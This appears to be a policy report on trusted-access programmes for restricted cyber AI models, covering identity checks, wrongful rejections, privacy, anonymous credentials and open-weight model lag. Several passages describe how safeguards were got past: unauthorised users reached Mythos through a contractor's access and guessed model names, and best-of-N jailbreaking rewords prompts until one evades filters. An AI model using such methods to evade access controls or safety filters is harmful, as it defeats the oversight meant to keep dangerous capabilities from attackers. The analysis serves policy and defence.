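Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since launch day. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documentation it had viewed. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the group had shown Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

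Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's report that the group met on Discord, a chat service, and hunted for information about unreleased models. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and so already had permission to use some of the company's models and software. A data breach at Mercor, an AI training company, had revealed how Anthropic named its earlier models, and the group used this to guess where Mythos was online.

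The unnamed person told Bloomberg the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. Its members had reportedly built simple websites and avoided cybersecurity prompts, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. The person also said the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems. It said it had no evidence that the access went beyond those systems or affected Anthropic's own systems. It didn't publicly confirm how the group got in or what the group did there.

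It is also unclear when the access ended. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published on 23 April, says the group still had access, but attributes this to Bloomberg's report from two days earlier. *US government suspects China-linked group accessed powerful AI model* (AI Pulse, 2026), a short summary of an article in The Verge, says the group had Mythos for two weeks before being cut off. Both could be true if the access ended soon after Bloomberg published its story.

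If Bloomberg's account is right, the group used a real worker's permission, which apparently covered more than anyone intended, so it didn't need a forged passport or a stolen password. Guessing a model's address shouldn't be enough to use it, because the system can check whether each person is approved for that model. A filter for cyberattacks would have had little to flag, since the group was making websites. Such use might look odd at a bank that had received Mythos to secure its software, but probably not at a contractor whose job was to try the model on all sorts of tasks.

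David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He thought thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access. If 40 organisations each gave access to 75 people, and each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 7 percent at any one organisation but about 95 percent across all 3,000 people (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The 75 is Anthropic's current limit for Red Team Access, but the number of organisations and the 1 in 1,000 chance are invented.

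A seat limit for each organisation has the same weakness as a message limit for each account, because the total keeps growing as the company approves more organisations. Anthropic could reduce the risk by limiting the total number of people with access, or by giving each person only the models and hours their work requires.

Lindner also said that if a Discord group could reach Mythos, China already had. This was a guess, but Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, later reported for Semafor that the White House had restricted Mythos in June partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access. The report relied on one unnamed person, and it was unclear which group this was or how it got in. Anthropic said that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their talks about the restrictions.

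## Who is wrongly shut out?

Trusted-access programmes wrongly shut out some honest people who can't pass the identity check, some who pass it but don't meet the other rules, and some who never apply. The rules are hardest on very small firms, testers who work alone, and defenders in countries the programmes don't cover. There are no public figures on how many honest applicants Anthropic or OpenAI turns away.

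A company that counted only its rejections would miss the honest people who never apply. Suppose 1,000 honest testers could use a higher access level (all figures are invented). Of these, 200 don't apply because they object to handing over a passport and a selfie, can't spare the time or expect to be refused. Of the 800 who apply, 84 fail the identity check, and reviewers turn down 72 of the rest. In total, 356 honest testers go without access, but the company counts only the 156 it rejected.

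### People who can't prove who they are

More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. That is down from just over a billion in 2017. More than half are children whose births nobody registered. In most regions nearly all adults have an ID, but in sub-Saharan Africa only about 80 percent do. In 12 developing countries, women are less likely than men to have an ID, and in Niger the gap is 20 percentage points.

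These figures overstate the effect on access to AI. Children can't apply anyway, and few adults without an ID would otherwise be paying for an AI model, since about 41 percent of them say they can't buy a SIM card. Identity checks are more likely to wrongly exclude someone like a refugee with years of security experience and an expired passport.

Many more likely applicants have a valid document that the software rejects. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for the federal government, recruited 3,991 people to find out how often this happens. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) report the results in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*. Between August 2023 and April 2024, participants used their own phones to photograph their ID cards and take selfies for five commercial products, in random order. The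 researchers reviewed the attempts by hand to screen out fraud, so a rejection was almost always a mistake.

| Product (code name) | Honest people rejected | Margin | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 points | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 points | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 points | Black participants and those with the darkest skin tones, rejected more often |
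| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 points | None |

The researchers called a product inequitable if a group's rate differed from the product's average by more than a margin. Hedgehog stayed within its margin although it rejected more than half of all participants. The margins are also wide because some groups were small. The group with the darkest skin tones had only 576 participants, and three other products came close to their upper limits for that group, so the finding that only one product treated them worse may be too reassuring.

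The true rejection rates could be higher, because the study counted only people who finished all five checks, and those who gave up may have found the technology harder to use. The results also don't show how many frauds each product caught, so Marmot could have rejected the fewest honest people partly because its check was easier for everyone to pass.

The best of five commercial products failed one honest person in ten, so a programme that relies on such a check should expect to reject many honest applicants. These numbers shouldn't be read as OpenAI's error rate, because the study doesn't name the vendors. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) lists six companies from a GSA privacy document, and Persona, which checks IDs for OpenAI, isn't among them.

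### People who pass the check and still don't qualify

Peter Lang, the invented hospital tester, would probably pass the identity check, but as an individual he can't apply for penetration-testing access at either company.

This restriction affects some independent workers more than others. Anthropic lists open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters among the people Defense Access is for, and that level lets them confirm that a flaw is real. That may be enough for a maintainer who wants to fix her own code, but a freelancer who develops exploits for a living needs more access and has to apply as a business.

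A one-person firm like Peter's can fail there too, because a firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs a second certified tester. A second tester makes the firm somewhat harder to fake, but is little evidence that the first is honest. A large firm may already have the accreditation because its corporate clients demand it. The rule therefore favours large firms, even if Anthropic only wanted evidence it could check.

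The process works well for some people. AppSec Santa (2026), a site about software security, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. This is one person's account, from when the programme had a single level.

OpenAI's account rules can exclude people who use company-managed accounts. Individuals must turn on Advanced Account Security, which OpenAI doesn't offer on those accounts, so an employee whose firm hasn't joined Daybreak can't qualify through one. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, one user reports running into this problem after months of approved access. They say OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal account, and that the new account then failed verification.

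The hardware key creates another barrier. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* notes that suitable keys may be unavailable in some countries, and that people with limited dexterity or vision may find them harder to use. In September, the key maker Yubico (2026) began offering its discounted pair of keys for OpenAI users in ten more countries, none of them in sub-Saharan Africa. People in countries without the discount can use other certified keys. Anyone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

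Individuals also need a paid plan. If the plan costs $20 a month and the key $50 (round figures for illustration), the first year costs $290. Peter could earn that back from one hospital contract, but a student in a poor country might have to give up several weeks' income. Users on Anthropic's cheapest paid plan must also buy extra usage credits to use Mythos.

### Defenders outside the United States

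Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI says it can't approve accounts in the excluded regions under its current identity-verification and eligibility requirements, but it doesn't name those regions. The reason may be that the verification service can't read local documents rather than that OpenAI distrusts people there. Either way, a tester in one of these regions is shut out, and no evidence about their work will help.

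Access to Anthropic's strongest model has also depended on politics. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, a commentary from an American think tank, attributes Europe's early exclusion partly to fear of EU fines and partly to Washington's declining trust in its allies. By June, Anthropic had offered the EU access after talks, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). OpenAI had decided to let the European Commission use its cyber model.

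Anthropic's June expansion covered organisations in more than 15 countries, so Chatham House slightly overstates the case when it writes that the rest of the world remained excluded. The American government could still interrupt these organisations' access, as its export controls did in June. Chatham House also reports fears that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their security.

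Being based in the US didn't guarantee access either. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* relays an Axios report that Anthropic had left the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, out of Glasswing in April. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos.

### When OpenAI removed people by mistake

On 19 August 2026, several users wrote on OpenAI's community forum that their Daybreak Blue access had disappeared, in some cases without notice. OpenAI replied in the thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users" and that those users would have to verify again. On its help page, OpenAI apologised and said the problem was its own error, but warned that reapplying didn't guarantee approval.

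The remaining evidence is individual users' posts, which nobody has independently confirmed. One user, who had been approved for more than a month, reported reapplying as instructed and being told they were ineligible. According to this user, support staff confirmed that the technical issue had caused the original loss but said they could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result. Another reported being blocked from a fourth attempt after three had failed. A third claimed that Persona had accepted their ID each time but OpenAI had still recorded a failure. The first user's account also appears in a second thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), so the two threads contain fewer separate cases than they seem to.

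OpenAI wrote that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from affected accounts, but it didn't make clear what the issue was. The fault may have erased valid approvals, or it may have approved people who should have failed, in which case some of the later refusals may have been correct. OpenAI hasn't said how many people lost access or how many got it back, so outsiders can't tell how many it wrongly shut out.

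Under either explanation, honest users lost a tool they relied on, some in the middle of a job. Their earlier approval and weeks of normal use didn't help them when they reapplied.

### Can a rejected applicant appeal?

Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days, and recommends doing so if something has changed or they have stronger evidence. Applicants keep any lower level of access they qualified for. Anthropic publishes the evidence it wants for Red Team Access, so a rejected firm can at least guess what was missing.

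OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals in August, according to its help page. By November, applicants could try again if the verification page offered another attempt. Support staff still can't override or explain a decision.

A second application isn't really an appeal, because nobody has to check whether the first decision was wrong. One user in the thread about failed verifications asked OpenAI only to check whether the failure in its records matched Persona's actual result, and said they weren't asking to be approved. By the user's account, several support agents replied that verification results can't be overridden. A company could confirm whether the two results match without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

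Appeals matter because most people an identity check rejects are probably honest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are dishonest, and the check catches all of them but also rejects 10.5 percent of the honest applicants, the rate for the best product in the GSA study. It would reject 1,040 honest people and 100 dishonest ones, so 91 percent of those rejected would be honest.

If an honest person's second attempt were independent of the first, one retry would reduce the 1,040 to about 109. In practice, the same scratched licence or poor camera will often fail twice. Retries also give forgers another chance. It would be safer to have a trained person review the second failure, perhaps on a video call, and to let the applicant use a different document.

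### What happened when banks dropped risky customers

A bank that wrongly keeps a criminal's account may face a large fine, but if it wrongly closes an honest customer's account, the customer suffers most of the harm. Suppose a charity that works in Syria earns its bank $300 a year but requires extra checks that cost $1,000. The bank loses $700 a year on the charity even if every payment is honest, so it has a good reason to close the account. Dropping a whole class of customers for such reasons, without judging each one, is called de-risking.

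In 2013, Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, the largest one serving Somalia. Somalia had almost no working banks, and many families there lived partly on money from relatives abroad. Dahabshiil won a court order that delayed the closure and gave it time to look for alternatives.

Small businesses lost service too. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border and reported in 2018 that an estimated 80 percent limited or didn't offer accounts for customers considered at high risk of money laundering, including small firms that deal mostly in cash. The banks did so because these customers brought closer regulatory oversight.

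Charities had a similar experience. *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (Eckert, Guinane and Hall, 2017) surveyed American nonprofits that work abroad, and two-thirds reported trouble with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, at 37 percent, while only 6 percent had lost an account. When transfers failed, 42 percent sometimes carried cash instead. Cash is much harder to trace than a bank transfer, so in these cases the banks' caution worked against the purpose of the rules.

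AI companies have an incentive similar to the one behind de-risking, in which banks drop whole groups of customers rather than assess each one. Wrongly approving an attacker could cause a disaster and a scandal, while wrongly rejecting a freelancer costs the company one subscription. Excluding a region, or reserving a level for organisations, also saves the company from reviewing the people affected. The comparison is weaker for everyday work, because people without approval can still use the ordinary models, whereas de-risking often left customers with no account.

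### Does selective access favour large companies?

The companies that receive the strongest cyber models first can find flaws that their rivals can't, and some of them sell security products. Anthropic named eleven other launch partners for Glasswing. Ten were large companies, including the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the eleventh was the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. ABI Research's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* argues that such limited access entrenches big vendors' advantages. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic to be let in, and large companies can spare more people for that than small ones.

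The argument for starting with big firms is that their software is so widely used. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital that runs Windows benefits without having access itself. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also promised to keep widening access, and expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools.

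The record for 2026 partly bears out that promise.

| When | What changed | Effect on smaller and foreign defenders |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations | Few included |
| June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries | Wider |
| June | Anthropic suspends Mythos 5, then restores it for a set of US organisations | Narrower, especially abroad |
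| September | OpenAI reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, and pledges $1 billion in subsidised access and support | Wider, starting in the US |
| October | Anthropic opens Mythos to applications, including from individuals | Much wider at the first level |
| November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards for Blue users | Individuals fall behind again |

Access to Mythos went from a list of about 50 chosen organisations to an open application process in six months. This is strong evidence against the claim that selective access locks everyone else out. But access widened mainly at the first level, so an individual may always be one level behind, even as the programme grows.

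Open-source maintainers have done better than other small defenders. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* welcomed the project because the best security tools had previously gone to organisations with large budgets. In August, Anthropic added $35 million in credits for open-source security, starting with a small number of larger grants, so a maintainer of an obscure but important library may have to wait.

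*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes hospitals and water utilities as trailing-edge organisations, which run critical systems with old software and few security staff. Access alone won't help a utility that has nobody to test the patches. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) acknowledges this and includes training and technical help in the $1 billion. OpenAI aimed to have the subsidised access used within six months, so it is too early to say how much of it will reach small utilities.

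The incumbency argument is strongest for companies that sell security. A patch to Windows helps people who have no access, but a better CrowdStrike product mainly helps CrowdStrike and its customers. A small competitor that couldn't apply for Mythos until October started six months later. Nobody has yet measured the effect of that delay. A fair test would compare sales and newly discovered flaws at vendors that had early access with those at similar vendors that didn't.

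## What does verification cost in privacy, and can the cost be reduced?

Users who verify themselves hand over an ID document, a scan of their face, details of their employer or clients, and often a stored record of sensitive work under their own name. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to reduce this loss of privacy by letting some organisations store the record themselves. Cryptographers have designed credentials that can prove that a user holds a licence, or enforce a ban, without revealing the user's name. These could replace many ordinary checks, but they are poorly suited to the most dangerous capabilities, because investigators would need to find the user after an attack.

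### Who holds what, and for how long?

Both companies use Persona to check IDs. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic doesn't copy the images to its own systems, but its staff can view them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them. CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* points out that Anthropic's privacy policy gives no retention period for IDs, selfies or face templates (numerical descriptions of a face).

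Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* sets an outer limit only for face scans. Persona may collect data the user never sends, such as device identifiers, an approximate location, and records from credit bureaus, phone companies and government registries. It doesn't sell the data or train AI on it, but a warrant or subpoena can force it to hand over face scans.

| Data | Who holds it | How long |
|---|---|---|
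| Face scan | Persona | Until the check ends, or up to three years after the person's last contact with Persona, as the client instructs |
| ID photo and selfie | Persona | As long as the client instructs |
| Prompts and answers on Claude Fable and Mythos | Anthropic | 30 days |
| Prompts and answers in OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs for its API | OpenAI | Up to 30 days by default |
| Consumer chats that the user lets Anthropic train on | Anthropic | Five years |

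The Claude figures come from Anthropic's *API and data retention* and *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. OpenAI may keep its logs longer if the law requires it, or to protect its services or other people from harm.

For Peter Lang, the invented hospital tester, the prompts are probably more sensitive than the passport. A month of his work could list flaws that a hospital hasn't fixed yet, and a thief could use that list as a guide to the hospital's network. Anthropic lets its staff read retained conversations only through a controlled process, for example after a filter flags something.

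### What happens when identity data leaks?

In October 2025, the chat service Discord announced that attackers had reached its customer-support data through an outside contractor. They may have obtained government ID photos that about 70,000 users had sent in to appeal decisions about their age. The attackers claimed to have far more. Discord named the contractor as 5CA, which denied that anyone had hacked its systems and suggested that human error was to blame.

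The security news site Cybernews reported a much larger exposure in February 2026. Its researchers had found a database with no password that contained about a billion personal records from 26 countries. They attributed it to IDMerit, a company that verifies identities for other businesses. The exposure doesn't prove that criminals copied the records, and a billion records may describe far fewer people.

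Neither leak came from Persona, but they show why the retention period matters. Suppose a service checks 10,000 people a day. If it deletes their documents after a day, a thief who breaks in gets about 10,000 people's documents. If it keeps them for three years, the thief gets documents from about 11 million people, who can't change their faces the way they could change a stolen password.

The Discord leak also shows that appeals create a privacy risk. Human review helps honest people whom the software wrongly rejects, but the reviewer has to see the document, so somebody has to keep it until the appeal is over.

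Some users have stopped trusting these services. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, Discord chose Persona for its age checks in February 2026, then reversed the decision after users objected to giving the company their IDs.

### Does showing ID put honest people off?

Nobody seems to have measured how many security testers or biologists avoid an AI programme because of its ID check. The closest evidence comes from other websites.

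Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, studied American states that required pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Searches for the largest site that obeyed the laws fell by 51 percent, while searches for the largest site that ignored them rose by 48 percent. Searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24 percent. The site that obeyed blocked visitors from many of these states instead of checking their ages, so the fall doesn't reflect only reluctance to show ID. But many adults, who could lawfully use the site, seem to have looked for one with no checks.

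In 2007, South Korea introduced a broader rule that required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011, hackers stole the data of about 35 million users from SK Communications, which ran two of the country's most popular sites. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, partly because it restricted speech without clearly reducing illegal posts.

People may also avoid lawful subjects when they think someone is recording them. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell sharply after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance. Those readers didn't have to show ID, so the study is about fear of being recorded, not identity checks. A virologist whose questions are stored under her name might well leave out a legitimate one that would look bad out of context.

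### Why a company can't judge a record it has deleted

Some organisations have zero data retention agreements, under which the AI company deletes prompts and answers after processing them. The company can still filter each request as it arrives, but it can't compare requests later. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that Anthropic mentions, an attacker rewords a prompt hundreds of times until a version gets past the safeguards, and each version may look unremarkable alone. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

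CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time without storing some information. It doesn't have to store everything, so a company could delete Peter's text and keep only a note that its filters flagged three of his requests in March. In 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and its filters' scores for up to seven years.

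Such notes reveal less about a user, but they are hard to challenge. If Peter disputes the three flags after the company has deleted the text, neither side can show whether the filters were right.

Thirty days is also short compared with the time it takes to build trust. After a clean year, the company would have one month of text and eleven months of notes. If an attacker waits seven months to use an exploit, the company will normally have deleted the text about six months earlier, unless a filter flagged it at the time.

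### Leaving the record with the customer

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, describes a way to look for patterns of misuse without Anthropic holding the text. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen logins. If it finds any, it creates a report that contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's security team investigates. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read the conversations.

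According to Pogorelec, by late November the system was in public beta on Anthropic's platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. Members of the Cyber Verification Program can't yet rely on it under the programme's rules. Anthropic will offer them customer-controlled storage once the system is generally available, and the programme's usual retention rule applies until then.

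OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the company's version, Private Safety Processing. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account, and a customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the text. OpenAI now lists the system among its API data controls, for approved customers that set up their own storage.

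OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that the filters flag. OpenAI also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, whatever the customer's settings.

When OpenAI previewed its system in August, its approach seemed very different from Anthropic's, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two in its headline. According to Gogia, Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold the alert. Anthropic announced its own customer-controlled storage within two weeks, which removed much of the difference.

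Both systems should work well for a bank worried about a dishonest employee or a stolen login, because the bank wants to catch the culprit. They are much weaker against a front company, which would be investigating its own misuse. OpenAI would at least see the category of the alert and could cut the company off. Anthropic's announcement describes flags sent to the customer but doesn't mention any sent to Anthropic.

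Investigating alerts also takes staff, and Gogia notes that zero retention only shifts this work to the customer. A large bank can cope with that, but Peter works alone, and neither system was built for individuals.

### Proving a licence without giving a name

Customer-controlled storage protects the text, but the AI company still knows who the customer is. With an anonymous credential, it wouldn't have to. This is a cryptographic token that proves a fact about its holder without revealing who the holder is. David Chaum proposed the idea in the 1980s, and Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published a practical version in 2001. If a national register of security testers issued such credentials (an invented example), Peter would use one like this:

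1. Peter's phone generates a long random number, his secret, and stores it.
2. Peter shows the register his passport and professional certificate. His phone also sends a commitment, which fixes the secret number without revealing it.
3. The register signs a token that combines the hidden secret with a few facts, such as "licensed tester", his date of birth and an expiry date.
4. When Peter visits the AI company, his phone doesn't send the token. It sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the company that he holds a valid token marked "licensed tester" and gives away nothing else.
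5. The company checks the proof using the register's public key, without contacting the register.

The phone uses new random numbers for each proof, so two visits by Peter look the same as visits by two different testers. Even if the company and the register compared their files, the proofs wouldn't help them identify the tester. Peter could use the same token elsewhere to prove that he is over 18 without giving his date of birth.

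Anthropic's age checks achieve part of this more simply. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, a company called Yoti checks the user's selfie or ID, deletes it, and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. This needs no new infrastructure, but the user would have to repeat the check for the next company that asked. With the credential, Peter shows his passport once, to the register, and never to the AI companies.

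### Banning someone without knowing who they are

A company that knows only that a visitor is a licensed tester has no account to ban. Tsang, Au and colleagues (2007) solved this problem in *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials*. At each visit, the user's device leaves a ticket made of two numbers:

ticket = (b, bˣ mod p)

Here x is the user's secret, p is a large prime, b is a new number for each visit, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. In this example, p = 23 and x = 6, which are far too small for real use. On Monday b is 5, and 5⁶ leaves a remainder of 8, so Peter's ticket is (5, 8). On Tuesday b is 7, and his ticket is (7, 4). With realistic numbers, nobody could work out x from the tickets or tell that the same person left both.

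If the company decides that Monday's visitor broke the rules, it adds (5, 8) to a blacklist. From then on, every visitor has to prove, without revealing their secret x, that it wouldn't have produced any ticket on the list. A tester whose secret is 9 would have produced (5, 11), so she can prove it. Peter can't, so the company has banned him without learning his name. Unlike earlier schemes, this one doesn't need a trusted third party that can unmask users.

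*BLACR* (Au, Kapadia and Susilo, 2012) extends the idea from bans to trust scores. The company attaches points to tickets, and users prove that the points on their tickets add up to at least a required threshold, without revealing the total or which tickets are theirs. If Peter has six confirmed reports worth 2 points each and one violation worth −3, he has 9 points. He can prove that he has at least 5, and he can't leave out the violation, because the proof has to cover the whole list.

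### One credential for each person

These bans fail if Peter can go back to the register and get a credential with a new secret. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) focuses on this gap. An issuer would give each person at most one credential, which the holder could use to prove they are a real person, not an AI. Each website would see its own pseudonym for the holder, the same one every time, but two websites couldn't match their users. A website could then limit each person to one account and make a ban last. This resembles the single pseudonym per community that Friedman and Resnick recommended for online marketplaces.

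If there were several issuers, one person could hold several credentials. Even five per person would seriously hinder an operation that needs 25,000 accounts. But a personhood credential doesn't show the holder's profession or intentions, so a company would also have to require a credential for the holder's professional licence. Adler and colleagues also warn that people could steal or transfer credentials, and that issuers could gain too much power over who can take part online.

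The largest attempt to give people digital credentials is the EU Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app that will hold official documents and let users share individual facts from them. EU law requires every member state to offer one by late December 2026, but Germany plans to launch its wallet in January 2027. Citizens don't have to use the wallet, and the law lets them use pseudonyms where a service has no legal need for their identity.

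The wallet's design gives weaker privacy than an anonymous credential. In 2024, cryptographers including Lysyanskaya criticised it for using ordinary digital signatures, which work like serial numbers. The designers' answer is to issue each user a batch of attestations and have the phone use each one only once. This stops two websites from recognising the same user, but an issuer that worked with a website could still match the signatures to a name.

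A European tester currently couldn't use the wallet to verify their identity for Claude, because Anthropic accepts only physical documents, not digital or mobile IDs. That rule may make sense while Persona has to inspect a photograph, but it forces users to submit a whole passport when a signed statement of one or two facts might be enough.

### Would anonymous credentials work for dangerous capabilities?

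Computing time was once a big obstacle. In the scheme by Tsang and colleagues, the work grows with every ticket on the blacklist. If each ticket took a millisecond (an invented figure), a list of 1,000 would add a second to each visit, and a list of a million would add almost 17 minutes. Rosenberg, Maller and Miers (2022) designed *SNARKBlock* so that the server's work grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so doubling a long list barely slows it down. In *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*, Frigo and shelat (2024) produced a proof about a standard digital ID in about 1.2 seconds on a phone, a delay that somebody waiting ten minutes for an AI agent to analyse malware would hardly notice.

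Lending is harder to prevent. If Peter lends his credential to a friend, the company can't notice the change because it sees no name or face. The issuer could require a chip that never releases the secret, so Peter would have to hand over his phone or pass on each request himself. In *How to Win the Clone Wars*, Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues (2006) also limit how many anonymous visits a user can make in each period, and a user who exceeds the limit can lose their anonymity. This would work well against a reseller with forty customers, but it wouldn't stop a friend who borrows the phone to ask one question.

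Unlinkable visits also make it easier to split up a harmful task. Someone who asked 20 questions in 20 sessions would look like 20 different testers, and the company couldn't see the pattern. The company could require one lasting pseudonym per user, as with personhood credentials, but then the text of the linked sessions may identify the user. For example, forty sessions about three hospitals in one town would soon point to Peter.

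Blacklists can still work when harm is discovered late, but only if the company has kept the right records. If a hospital learns in October that its attacker wrote the exploit in a session in March, the company can blacklist the ticket from that session only if it still has the ticket and something that connects the session to the exploit, usually the session's text. So even if users' names are hidden, the company has to decide how long to keep their prompts.

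A ban would also not be enough after a mass killing, because the police would need a name. A referral that identified the user only as a "licensed tester" would give them little to start with. OpenAI already makes regular referrals to the police, though Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison, so it is hard to know whether 200 is a lot.

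One compromise is to attach an encrypted name to each visit. Peter's phone would encrypt his name with the public key of an outside body and prove that it had encrypted the right one. The AI company would store the encrypted name but couldn't read it. After an attack, the outside body could decrypt it. The key could also be split between a court and a privacy regulator so that neither could decrypt the name alone. Users would then have to trust these bodies, which is what Tsang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

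For malware analysis, the company could probably do without the user's name if it had proof of a licence and could make bans last. For work on pandemic viruses, it should require at least a sealed name. Anonymity would also protect a virologist less than it would protect Peter, because her institution has to vouch for her and already knows what she works on.

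## Does restricting access reduce harm when similar models are available?

Restricting a model reduces harm only while attackers have nothing nearly as good. In cybersecurity, that period has recently lasted about four to seven months, after which anyone could download a model of similar ability. The restriction gives defenders time, and it helps more if they fix a lot of software before that time runs out. Biology has no equivalent of a software patch, but the possible harm is so large that even a restriction that reduces the risk only slightly may be worthwhile.

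The objection to restricting access is that attackers will switch to an open-weight model, whose developer can't check who downloads it, watch what they do with it or ban them. If such a model could write the same exploit, an attacker who failed Anthropic's checks would lose very little. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the security newsletter Risky Business News, takes this view. It interprets a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users, and it agrees with that assessment.

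### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts the general ability of old and new models on one scale. For each open model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months.

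That lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because no better open model came out. Raschka counted only publicly available closed models, so open models may be further behind the ones that companies reserve for vetted users. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of general ability, found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026.

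A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict its hacking ability. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind in general ability at release. But it failed in all 41 attempts when NIST tested whether it could write exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target. The best cyber models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average.

Epoch AI therefore has a separate index for cybersecurity. In October, Barry compared open and closed models on this index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and closed models had reached its level six to seven months earlier.

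Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models directly to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. With five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from February. When attacking a simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

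These results put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI considers the network test weaker evidence, because it used few networks and a model may stall on a long job for reasons unrelated to hacking skill. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

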